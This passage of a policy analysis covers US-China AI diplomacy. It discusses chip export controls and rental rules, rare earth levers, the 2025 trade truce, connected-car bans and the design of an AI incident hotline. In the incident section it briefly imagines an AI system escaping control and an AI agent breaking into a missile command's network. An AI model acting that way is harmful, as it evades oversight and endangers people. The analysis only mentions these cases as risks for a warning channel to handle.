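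A scandal probably hastened the rule, which officials were already preparing. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and American investigators suspect it of diverting other chips to China itself. Huang resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to the Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the rule deals mainly with rental, and smuggling chips into China was already illegal. A measure on remote access had also long been under discussion, as the headline of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* indicates.

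According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the next day that the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The ministry's statement did not mention the AI dialogue, and Xi went ahead with the meeting two days later.

### China's levers

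Beijing's strongest lever is its licensing of rare earth exports. In April 2025 Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production for lack of rare-earth magnets. In October it announced controls on five more, along with mining and refining equipment, battery materials and very hard industrial materials.

The October package also copied the American method of controlling sales of goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to sell certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials were to review applications case by case if they were for use in making advanced chips or in AI research with potential military uses. According to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025), the package extended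 the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, much as an American rule had done ten days earlier.

China's mineral controls were a major factor in pushing Washington to negotiate, according to *Rare earth general licenses, soybean purchases show durability of US-China trade truce*, an analysis by the consultancy Trivium China. The controls should become less effective as other countries open mines and refineries, but that takes years. American chip restrictions have the same drawback, since each one gives Chinese buyers another reason to support Huawei.

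Beijing can also refuse what Washington offers. Soon after the United States allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to bring in H200s. Later that month it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for several large companies. Beijing seems to want enough American chips to keep its AI developers competitive, but not so many that Huawei loses its home market.

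In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict companies' deployment of certain models on servers abroad, but would still let them offer those models to foreigners through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The Ministry of Commerce said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

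In talks on an AI agreement, Beijing could offer to relax the draft's restrictions in return for American concessions. The draft would also create an office with the power to stop a Chinese company from sending a dangerous model abroad. Beijing would need that power if it ever promised to keep such models from third parties.

### What the trade truce exchanged

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company they own at least half of. This Affiliates Rule would have covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. China announced its package of rare earth export controls on 9 October. After Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of the month, each government suspended its new measure for a year in exchange for the other's, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes. Both suspensions now run to 10 January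 2027.

| The United States suspended | China suspended |
|---|---|
| The Affiliates Rule | The rare earth, battery and equipment controls of October 2025 |
| Measures against China's shipping industry | Port fees on US-linked ships and an inquiry into shipping supply chains |
| Part of its tariffs | An additional tariff of 24% on American goods, while keeping one of 10% |
| | Measures against 11 US companies on one blacklist and 16 on another |

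China also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies and to let Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with Chinese owners, resume exports from its factories in China.

The truce left the most important controls on both sides in place. It did not cover American restrictions on advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, it is ambiguous whether the truce covered China's April 2025 licensing requirements for rare earths. Beijing has since issued some exporters general licences, which cover many shipments at once. China had also banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. The suspension of that ban was set to end separately, in late November 2026, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*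 (2026).

Both governments have also added restrictions during the truce. In August, China responded to American measures by tightening controls on drone parts going to the United States, a response its Ministry of Commerce called generally restrained, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). In October, the Trump administration ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, an order the ministry condemned as discriminatory, according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

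The suspended curbs return when the truce lapses unless the two governments act. That gives both a reason to keep talking, but a missed deadline could restart the dispute without anyone deciding to. Bessent said in September that he was exploring "a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), but did not promise one by January. American courts have also ruled some of Trump's tariffs invalid. Washington plans to replace them under another law, and China says it may adjust its own tariffs in response, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

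After the Beijing summit, the two governments also set up a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive" goods. It first met on 13 November, by video, Ng reports. Its first large task is to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, with farm products prominent on the Chinese list. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the board's remit apparently excludes advanced chips, AI and export controls. This protects trade in goods such as soybeans from disputes about chips, but it leaves the two governments without a regular body for settling the chip dispute, so Bessent and his Chinese counterparts handle it themselves.

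The truce worked partly because each side can easily see whether the other is complying. An American manufacturer knows within weeks whether its rare earths have arrived, and a Chinese subsidiary knows whether its American supplier will still sell to it. Either government can also restore its curbs almost at once. A promise about how a company trains or tests a model is not as easy to check or as quick to reverse.

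### The gap in compute

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Chinese companies can use more than their country's share by renting chips abroad, a supply the November rule is meant to cut.

China's production of AI chips remains small. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. A 910C does about four fifths as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H200, so by that measure the planned output equals fewer than half a million H200s. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast in December 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 output would be about 4% of Nvidia's,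 and that this share would then fall because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. These plans and forecasts are a year old, and each comes from someone with a stake or a position in the dispute. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as planned, the gap with Nvidia would be very large.

Chinese models trail by only four to eight months despite the wide compute gap, partly because following takes fewer resources than leading. A developer can learn from a rival's published results and from its model's answers. Developers also use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments, rather than for a model's final training. A shortage may therefore appear first as slow service, strict usage limits and fewer experiments, rather than as a much weaker best model. The small lag doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how far Chinese models would have advanced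 without them.

### How controls affect an AI agreement

Many Chinese officials and scholars, along with some American critics, argue that export controls undermine the talks because the US says it wants to make AI safe for everyone while openly trying to keep China behind. Chinese officials can then see a proposal to count chips or limit training as another export control, and an American safety test as a way to learn what China has. Chinese delegates complained about the restrictions in Geneva in 2024. Their suspicion is reasonable, since the stated purpose of the November rule is to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips.

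If controls alone prevented talks, Beijing should have pulled back after each new restriction and become more willing after each relaxation.

| American decision | AI diplomacy that followed |
|---|---|
| October 2023: tighter chip controls | Xi agreed to AI talks at Woodside a month later |
| December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory | No talks before Biden left office seven weeks later |
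| July 2025: H20 sales allowed again | Xi mentioned AI in Busan, but no talks followed directly |
| January 2026: H200 sales allowed | The two presidents agreed on an AI dialogue in May |
| May 2026: guidance on Chinese companies' foreign branches | First round of talks and agreement on the incident channel in September |
| November 2026: rule on remote access | Xi discussed AI with Trump three days later, but neither side published a result from the November round |

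The pattern does not support the strong form of the argument. Beijing agreed to talk soon after the tightening of 2023, and it kept to the September talks after the May guidance. When it suspended arms-control talks in July 2024, it cited arms sales to Taiwan. The silence about the November round fits the argument better, although other explanations are possible. The table can't settle the matter, because it has only six cases and elections and summits affected several of them. It also tests only whether Beijing will attend meetings. Suspicion about American motives would matter most if Washington asked to see Chinese data centres or unreleased models, which no agreement so far has required.

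Defenders of the controls think the US lead in computing power should help diplomacy. They argue that a China short of chips has more to gain from a limit on both sides, because it would lose an unrestricted race. And if training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips that few companies can make, the countries that control the supply could notice a violation and withhold chips from the violator. Chips might also be used for verification.

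The record since 2024 gives this view little direct support. China made its one military AI commitment, at Lima, when the controls were tight, but it gave up almost nothing by doing so. When the controls hurt in 2025, Beijing restricted rare earth exports and obtained relief without promising anything about AI. Its reluctance to buy the H20 also suggests that it values self-sufficiency more than some Americans assumed. However, Washington never really tried to use its chip lead to win concessions on AI. It relaxed the rules on the H20 in connection with magnets and took a share of the revenue, and it allowed exports of the H200 without announcing any AI commitment from Beijing in return. Chip controls have therefore not produced concessions on AI, but the record does not rule out that they could.

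A threat to withhold chips loses force as China learns to make its own, and the threat itself speeds up that learning. If Washington wants to use its compute lead to get an agreement, it would do better to bargain while the lead is large, but a large lead also makes American officials feel that they don't need to bargain.

The two governments could also trade relief from export controls for commitments on AI. The truce is a useful precedent because it showed that export controls can be negotiated. Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls* described it as a sign that Beijing was willing to link such controls to wider trade talks, and Washington had done the same by suspending the Affiliates Rule. Trump has left some room for a deal. In Shenzhen, according to China Money Network, he appeared to distinguish the most advanced chips, which he would keep from China, from less advanced ones that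 American companies could go on selling.

Such a trade would be harder than the one in Busan because Washington can't take back chips that have reached China if Beijing later breaks its promise. If the United States licensed 600,000 H200s at once, China could receive them all and then abandon the bargain. If it licensed 50,000 a month, China would lose the remaining 550,000 by abandoning the bargain after the first month. Even with monthly licences, Washington would still need some way to tell whether China was keeping its promise.

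Of the ways to exchange chips for AI commitments, renting out compute exposes the United States least, because the owner of a data centre abroad can cut off a customer within minutes. The November rule, perhaps unintentionally, makes such a trade possible by letting BIS approve Chinese customers case by case. Washington could allow more rental while an AI agreement held and stop it if the agreement failed. However, Chinese companies might refuse to rely on compute that Washington could switch off, and BIS has not suggested using licences this way.

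There is no public sign that either government has offered to trade chips for an AI commitment. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that keeping the subjects separate has advantages, since an exchange about testing methods can survive a quarrel over chips only if neither side makes one depend on the other.

### Treasury, Commerce and the new Congress

A deal would also need someone in Washington with the authority to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, but its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unusual for a department to announce that others wrote its rule.

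The week before, Bessent had said publicly that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. ABC News reports that Commerce and the Justice Department responded with a chronology in which Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month.

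The Treasury pressed for the tougher measure even though it leads the trade talks with China, while Commerce, which enforces the controls, may have delayed to protect relations. It is unclear how much of the dispute is about policy and how much is about avoiding blame for Megaspeed. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, says officials in Beijing attribute the latest curbs to divisions within the administration, which gives them a reason to rely on Trump personally.

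The split between Treasury and Commerce has mixed effects on the AI talks. Bessent now has a large say over both the chip controls and the dialogue, so he could link the two if Trump agreed. But the government's best testers of AI models work at CAISI, which is part of Commerce. If the two departments are fighting, the officials negotiating on AI safety may not get much help from those testers.

Congress could narrow the president's choices. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for strict controls on advanced chips. Many Republicans want the same. The House has passed a bill by the Republican Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News. Senate bills would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, require the Commerce Department to track chips after export,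 and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Any bill that has not become law before the new Congress begins must start again.

A president can veto such a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. But the new majority can make chip sales harder without passing a law. Its committees can summon Lutnick and Nvidia's executives, demand the licensing records and attach conditions to the budget. Stricter enforcement of existing rules will therefore probably come before new laws.

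If Congress reviewed chip licences, it would be much harder to trade chips for AI commitments, because Beijing could not be sure that Trump would be able to deliver. That prospect could also encourage Beijing to settle sooner. The truce expires about a week after the new Congress convenes, and Garcia Herrero says Xi's team must "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier parts of the administration before the Miami summit in mid-December. The summit is probably the two presidents' last chance to settle anything about chips in person before Democrats run the committees.

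## Electric vehicles and connected cars

Electric cars affect the prospects for an AI agreement only indirectly. Neither government has proposed including them, and the AI passages that both published in September do not mention them. Disputes over cars could make an agreement harder to reach. They increase suspicion of the other country's networked products, go to the same trade negotiators, mobilize powerful groups in Congress and can interrupt the supply of chips and batteries. Cars could also make an agreement easier to reach if Washington offered Chinese carmakers access to the US market as part of a wider bargain.

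### Who makes the cars and who lets them in

The International Energy Agency estimated that China built more than 70% of the world's electric cars in 2024 and over three quarters of their batteries. *中美谈完，日本车企松了口气，但分析人士说别高兴太早* (2026), a Guancha article relaying a Nikkei Asia report, cites forecasts that Chinese brands will have 24% of the world car market in 2026, up from 15% in 2021, and that China's car exports will pass 10 million for the first time. In the second quarter of 2026, electric cars made up about 34% of new car sales in China, 16% worldwide and 6% in the United States.

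By common estimates, China's factories can build about twice as many cars as Chinese drivers buy. This overcapacity, which other governments blame on Chinese subsidies, pushes manufacturers to export at low prices. The United States has kept out almost all Chinese cars. Its tariffs on Chinese electric cars exceed 100%, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says he would be OK with China building cars* (2026). *Chinese EVs are circling the US market* (Popa, 2026) puts them at 125%, which matches the separate 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars plus the general 25% tariff on imported cars. At 125%, a car worth $20,000 at the port costs the importer $45,000.

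Canada and the European Union offer much better terms.

| Market | Duty on electric cars built in China | Other limits | Chinese-owned car plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 100% | Ban on connected cars from Chinese-linked makers | Allowed in principle, but the ban also covers the cars they build |
| Canada | 6.1% within a quota | Quota of 49,000 cars in the first year | Ottawa hopes for joint ventures |
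| European Union | 10%, plus 7.8% to 35.3% depending on the maker | A maker can promise a minimum price instead of paying the extra duty | BYD has built one in Hungary |

Canada agreed to its quota in January 2026, in return for lower Chinese tariffs on canola and other farm goods. The quota is less than 3% of the Canadian market, but it puts Chinese carmakers "just over the Detroit River", according to CBS News' *Is China's EV market takeover inevitable*. About a week after the deal, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all Canadian goods if Canada became a route for Chinese products.

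Europe imposed its extra duties in 2024 to offset subsidies. In January 2026 the European Commission published guidance on the minimum prices that could replace those duties. Europe's terms make Chinese cars more expensive but still allow their sale, while the American rules aim to exclude them.

### The American rule on connected vehicles

A connected car carries cameras, microphones, satellite positioning and a mobile link through which its maker can change the software. A hostile government with access to that link could record where people go and what the cameras see, and might also be able to interfere with the car. The Office of Senator Bernie Moreno's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026) adds that a car can map the infrastructure around it.

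BIS, which also runs the chip controls, finalized a rule to address these risks in the last week of the Biden administration. It covers passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) and two of their systems. One connects the car to the outside world by mobile network, satellite, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The other lets a highly automated car drive itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025) sets out when each ban begins.

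| From | What the rule prohibits |
|---|---|
| Model year 2027 | Importing or selling cars whose connection or self-driving software has a sufficient link to China or Russia |
| Model year 2027 | Sales of new connected cars by makers with such a link, even if they build the cars in the United States |
| Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year | Importing connection hardware with such a link, or cars that contain it |

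Importers and manufacturers must certify each year that they comply. BIS can permit an otherwise forbidden sale through a general authorisation for low-risk cases or a specific one for a single company. Carmakers began to need these permissions in 2026, as they prepared their 2027 models. Ford asked to keep importing its Chinese-built Lincoln Nautilus, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026).

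The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first considered six systems, including driver assistance and battery management. It settled on two after companies objected that a broader rule would cover parts that posed little danger, as it explains in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). In the same document, BIS says it singled out China because Chinese law can compel companies to help the security services and because Chinese hackers have already planted malicious software in American infrastructure networks.

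Neither government has publicly shown that anyone has used a passenger car for sabotage, but it is technically possible. In 2025 the Oslo transport company Ruter tested a bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and found that Yutong could reach the bus's battery and power controls through a mobile link, and so could in theory have stopped it. Many Western manufacturers also update their vehicles remotely, so the danger depends on who controls the maker as well as on the technology.

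### China's limits on Tesla

China was the first of the two countries to worry about the other's cars. In 2021 its military barred Teslas from its compounds because of the cars' cameras, and some state agencies told staff not to drive them to work. In 2022 the resort of Beidaihe kept Teslas out for two months around the Communist Party leaders' summer retreat.

Beijing also wrote general rules for carmakers, which since October 2021 have had to store sensitive data, including images of military areas, inside China and pass a security review before sending any of it abroad. Tesla opened a data centre in Shanghai, and in April 2024 a Chinese industry association announced that Tesla's Shanghai-built models met the association's data standards, which required the company to blur faces outside the car and process cabin recordings on board. Tesla then said that local authorities had lifted their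 restrictions on its cars, although restrictions may well have remained at military sites.

Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that Beijing would not let Tesla send its driving video from China abroad to train its driving software, while Washington would not let the company do the training in China. Tesla used public videos of Chinese streets instead.

The two countries' technical requirements are also diverging. New Chinese cars with driver assistance will have to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management, according to *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026). Chinese regulators want these functions for road safety, but an American official would see remote management as the access that the US rule is meant to deny.

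The AI dialogue began more than a year after the American rule took effect, so suspicion of cars did not prevent it. That suspicion could do more damage to an agreement that relied on companies' assurances. If Chinese law makes every Chinese company's product unsafe, however honest its engineers, Washington could not accept a Chinese developer's safety report either. BIS does not take its argument that far, since it can authorise individual sales under conditions. A negotiator on AI testing could ask for the same flexibility.

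### Cars in the trade talks

The AI talks began in the trade channel that also covers tariffs and overcapacity, so a long fight over cars could leave Bessent and his Chinese counterparts with less time for AI, though it hasn't so far. Cars apparently did not come up at the Washington summit, according to Guancha. The German Marshall Fund's *A Trump-Xi Summit Scorecard* recounts that Trump's economic priority there was a reliable supply of rare earths, and that Beijing was reportedly delivering only two thirds of what it had promised. The two sides also discussed soybeans and coal, and still set up the AI dialogue.

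Cars may stay off the agenda because the American market is closed to Chinese cars, which leaves the two countries little car trade to argue about. China sends its surplus elsewhere, so disputes tend to arise in third countries, where Washington presses governments to keep Chinese cars out. Mexico raised its tariff on them to 50% in January 2026, and Beijing opened an investigation into the increase. If other governments do the same as Mexico, China's carmakers would have fewer places to sell, and Beijing would have more reason to raise the subject with Washington.

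### Carmakers, unions and Congress

Domestic politics is a greater obstacle, though mainly to a deal that includes cars. The data provider Cox Automotive projected that Ford, General Motors and Stellantis would account for just over 36% of new American car sales in the third quarter of 2026, their lowest combined share on record. The three companies fear cheaper Chinese rivals, and so do foreign carmakers with American factories. In September, six industry groups whose members include Toyota, Volkswagen, Hyundai and Tesla asked Trump to "keep the door firmly shut" to Chinese carmakers, according to Reuters' *Auto industry urges Trump to keep Chinese automakers out* (2026). The groups argued that Chinese plants in America would only move jobs from existing ones.

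Unions agree with the companies on this. The United Auto Workers, the Teamsters, the machinists and the steelworkers support the Connected Vehicle Security Act, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026). The bill would put a stricter version of the BIS rule into law. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in July, even though the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had warned that the bill needed substantial changes, according to Li's *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (2026).

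One difficulty was deciding how much Chinese ownership should make a carmaker subject to the restrictions. The bill as introduced set numerical ownership thresholds, which the BIS rule lacks, and covered cars designed in China as well as cars built there, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime*. A low threshold could affect Mercedes-Benz, because a Chinese state carmaker and the chairman of the Chinese company Geely each own just under a tenth of it.

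On 2 December four sponsors announced that the House and Senate sides had agreed on a text in principle. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* describes the latest House version:

- From 1 January 2027, Chinese-linked companies could not build, import or sell vehicles that were mainly designed or made in China.
- The software ban would still start with model year 2027, and the hardware ban on 1 January 2030.
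- The hardware list would include some electronics in electric-car batteries, which BIS had left out.
- Violators would pay $1.5 million or five times the value of the sale, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.
- The restrictions would expire after 15 years unless the commerce secretary certified that national security still required them.

IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026) reports that neither chamber has passed the bill yet. The House may vote on it in the week of 7 December under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, the same share needed to override a veto. If the bill becomes law, Trump would lose most of his power to offer Chinese cars access to the US market in negotiations, because he can order BIS to rewrite its own rule but cannot order it to change a statute.

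None of these groups has campaigned against the AI talks. An agreement limited to incident warnings or safety tests would not harm car workers. But if a package traded car access for AI commitments, legislators from Michigan and Ohio would judge it mainly as a car deal. One of the bill's leaders, John Moolenaar, also chairs the House committee on China, which presses for tight chip controls. In a dispute over cars, he could use that position to attack an AI deal.

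### Nexperia and the parts that cars share with AI

The industries also depend on each other's parts, and a 2025 dispute over simple chips showed how quickly trouble can spread. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes diodes and transistors that often cost a few cents each. A car needs hundreds of them. Nexperia makes much of its silicon in Germany and Britain but sends about 70% of its products to Dongguan in southern China for packaging. Washington blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024.

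On 29 September 2025 the Affiliates Rule extended the blacklisting to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions, saying that the company's Chinese chief executive was endangering European production and know-how. A Dutch court then suspended him. The Dutch government denied acting for Washington, but court papers showed that American officials had said in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace him to escape the blacklist.

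China banned exports from the Dongguan factory on 4 October. Carmakers hold little stock and can't quickly approve a new supplier, so a shortage of even these cheap parts can stop an assembly line. By the end of the month, Honda had halted a plant in Mexico. The truce reached in Busan let exports resume and suspended the Affiliates Rule. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia's European and Chinese operations remained in dispute over wafers and payments, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation and kept the chief executive from returning to the job.

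None of the governments involved was trying to stop a Japanese company from building cars in Mexico. For AI diplomacy, the case shows that a technical change to a blacklist can reach presidents within five weeks and take up time at a summit. No official AI talks were under way at the time, so the case is not evidence that such a dispute would end them.

The US chip controls affect Chinese carmakers more when they train driving software, which takes data-centre chips, than when they buy chips for their cars. Nvidia's Orin, which many Chinese electric cars use, does about 254 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. This gives it a total processing performance, the measure used in the controls, of about 2,000, well below the limit of 4,800. The controls can also affect chips that Chinese carmakers design themselves. Nio says its driving chip has more than 50 billion transistors, enough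 that a foreign factory would probably have to show BIS that the chip is not a restricted AI chip.

China has the advantage in batteries. In July 2025 it began requiring licences to export the technology for making the key material in lithium iron phosphate batteries, the cheap type that Chinese companies dominate. The truce suspends broader controls on high-performance batteries and the machines that make them. Ford relies on technology from the Chinese company CATL for its battery plant in Michigan, and American data centres use large batteries for backup power. A Chinese battery embargo would therefore hurt American AI companies as well as carmakers, though much less than losing their chips would.

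### Chinese factories as something to offer

Washington could also offer Beijing access to the American car market. Trump said on 11 September that he would be "okay" with Chinese companies building cars in the United States if they hired Americans, as Japanese companies do, but he ruled out imports from China or Mexico. Before the summit, many in the industry expected him to use cars as a bargaining chip, and some analysts predicted a "grand deal". Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, spoke of rumours that Chinese cars would be part of "a larger deal". Trump called this a "total phony rumour". BYD executives travelled to the United States during Xi's visit but did not attend the state dinner, and no car deal followed.

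Some analysts still think Chinese companies will enter the American market. Guancha reports that Michael Dunne, a former General Motors executive, thinks American carmakers might eventually sell electric cars with Chinese technology in the United States. Popa suggests partnership may be Detroit's best option. A consultant at Arthur D. Little argues that closed markets weaken competition and raise prices. But Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thinks the United States is unlikely to loosen its restrictions soon because Congress and the industry so strongly oppose it. The agreement among members of Congress since then supports his view.

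China's interest is uncertain too. If Chinese makers won 5% of the American market, they would sell about 800,000 cars a year, equal to 8% of China's expected exports. Those sales would be valuable, but building the cars in America would put most of the jobs there and could leak some of the know-how. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Beijing had delayed approval of a BYD plant in Mexico because it feared BYD's technology would reach the United States.

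If Washington made a concession in return for a Chinese promise on AI, allowing Chinese car plants in the United States would have one advantage over selling chips. The plants would remain under American law, so Washington could stop their sales if Beijing broke the promise. But that power also makes the offer less attractive to China. Zhang Xiang, an industry expert quoted in *US' open door for Chinese automakers little more than a verbal gesture* (Chi, 2026), says a plant would take three to four years to finish, and a new administration might have changed the policy by then. The next president takes office in January 2029, so a company that started building now would depend on the policy of a president who has not yet been elected.

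No official in either country has publicly tied car access to an AI commitment. Letting American companies license Chinese battery technology for plants they own would be a more realistic offer than letting BYD sell cars in the United States, and either government could stop the arrangement. Even this offer would need exceptions from the battery provisions now before Congress. In return, Beijing would probably be more patient on trade rather than accept a limit on AI.

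### Car data rules as a model for AI

The two countries fear the same thing from each other's cars, so in principle they could adopt matching rules. Each could admit the other's cars if the maker stored data locally, let an independent laboratory examine the software and sent updates through a server in the host country. China's treatment of Tesla is a partial precedent, because Tesla regained some access after meeting published conditions. Both countries also belong to a 1998 United Nations agreement for writing common technical standards for vehicles, and experts under that agreement have worked on a standard for automated driving.

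Software updates are the main technical weakness of such an arrangement, because the maker can change a car's behaviour after a laboratory has approved it. The host country could require the laboratory to approve each update and cars to reject unapproved ones, but this would delay urgent repairs, and examiners can still miss a well-hidden flaw. AI testers face the same problem when a developer alters a model after its evaluation.

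American objections to Chinese cars are partly economic, which would make them harder to resolve than the engineering questions. Slotkin calls the cars "an issue of both economic and national security", and the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) gives jobs and subsidies at least as much weight as data. A laboratory can check where a car sends its data, but even a perfect result would not help a worker who expects to lose a job to BYD. Safety tests for AI are less likely to meet this economic objection, as long as nobody treats passing them as permission to sell.

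Matching rules would also cover only what crosses a border. China could set terms for Tesla because Tesla wanted to sell cars there, and it can do the same for a foreign AI service. But a frontier model that an American company trains and uses at home is not subject to Chinese inspection. Car rules are therefore a reasonable model for trade in AI products but a poor one for limiting what each country develops.

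## Warning each other about AI incidents

An incident channel requires less of the two governments than other AI agreements because it does not limit what either of them builds. It is meant to stop one country from mistaking an accident with the other's AI for an attack. The September texts left gaps on staffing and thresholds, and by 17 November the two governments had not filled them or said what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither appears to have done so since.

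For a warning to work, someone has to notice the incident, the company has to tell its government, and the government has to judge it serious enough to pass on. An office then has to send the alert, and the other government has to check it and respond sensibly. If each of these six steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process succeeds only 53% of the time.

### From detection to reply

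| Step | What is publicly settled | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the incident | Nothing | Who watches models that anyone can download |
| The company tells its government | Some domestic reporting rules | Whether they cover an AI system that escapes but hurts nobody |
| The government judges it | The incident must be "serious", by Bessent's account | What "serious" means |
| An office sends the alert | The line will be direct | Which office, and who may approve a message |
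| The other side checks it | Nothing | What evidence an alert must contain |
| The other side replies and acts | Nothing | How fast, and whether it holds back in the meantime |

A company that runs its model on its own servers can see much of what the model does, but nobody has that view of an open-weight model, which a criminal in a third country can run on rented chips. Bessent said each government would report serious incidents involving its own models. Washington could do this for OpenAI's systems, but Beijing would often know no more than anyone else about a copy of Kimi or DeepSeek that someone else was running. The two governments would learn of more incidents if each also reported those it saw on its own territory, whichever country's model was involved.

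California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Chinese rules give most network operators only four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. But the Chinese rules mainly cover damage to an operator's own network, so a Chinese laboratory whose AI agent broke into someone else's network might not think they applied. A company also has reasons to delay, since a report can lead to lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators.

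Elmgren and Koh offer the fullest public design for a channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the think tank IAPS. They think domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but would start building the channel anyway because the risks are growing quickly. They also see some Chinese interest, since China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

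Before the September summit, Washington proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Their definition excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines.

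Both definitions depend on how dangerous the incident is. A better test would also take into account how likely the other government is to misread it. Let *p* be the chance that the other government notices the incident and mistakes it for an attack, *L* the harm that would follow, and *c* the harm to the sender from an alert that reveals secrets and causes embarrassment. An alert is worth sending when *pL* is greater than *c*. If *L* is 500 times *c*, a chance of misreading above 0.2% is enough. By this test, an AI agent that entered a missile command's network without doing any damage would deserve an immediate alert, while one that damaged a power station in its own country might not.

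The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes an "AI red phone" and, separately, a definition of the "genuine security threat" that would lead both countries to slow frontier development. The threshold for sending an alert should stay separate from the threshold for slowing development, because an official who thought an alert might oblige American companies to slow down would hesitate to send it.

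The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the 2024 talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trade officials run the current talks. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department should host the American end of a channel for warnings, with technical help from CAISI, and that China's Foreign Ministry should work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Xiao would start smaller, with a designated emergency contact in each relevant agency.

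The quarrel between the Treasury and Commerce makes it harder for the United States to choose which office gets the job. Whichever office it chooses will need people on duty at night who can send a first message without waiting for a cabinet secretary's approval.

### What Washington and Moscow learned

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach John F. Kennedy. The US and Soviet governments set up a hotline the following year. It used a teleprinter rather than a telephone because written messages gave translators time to get the words right. Operators tested it every hour.

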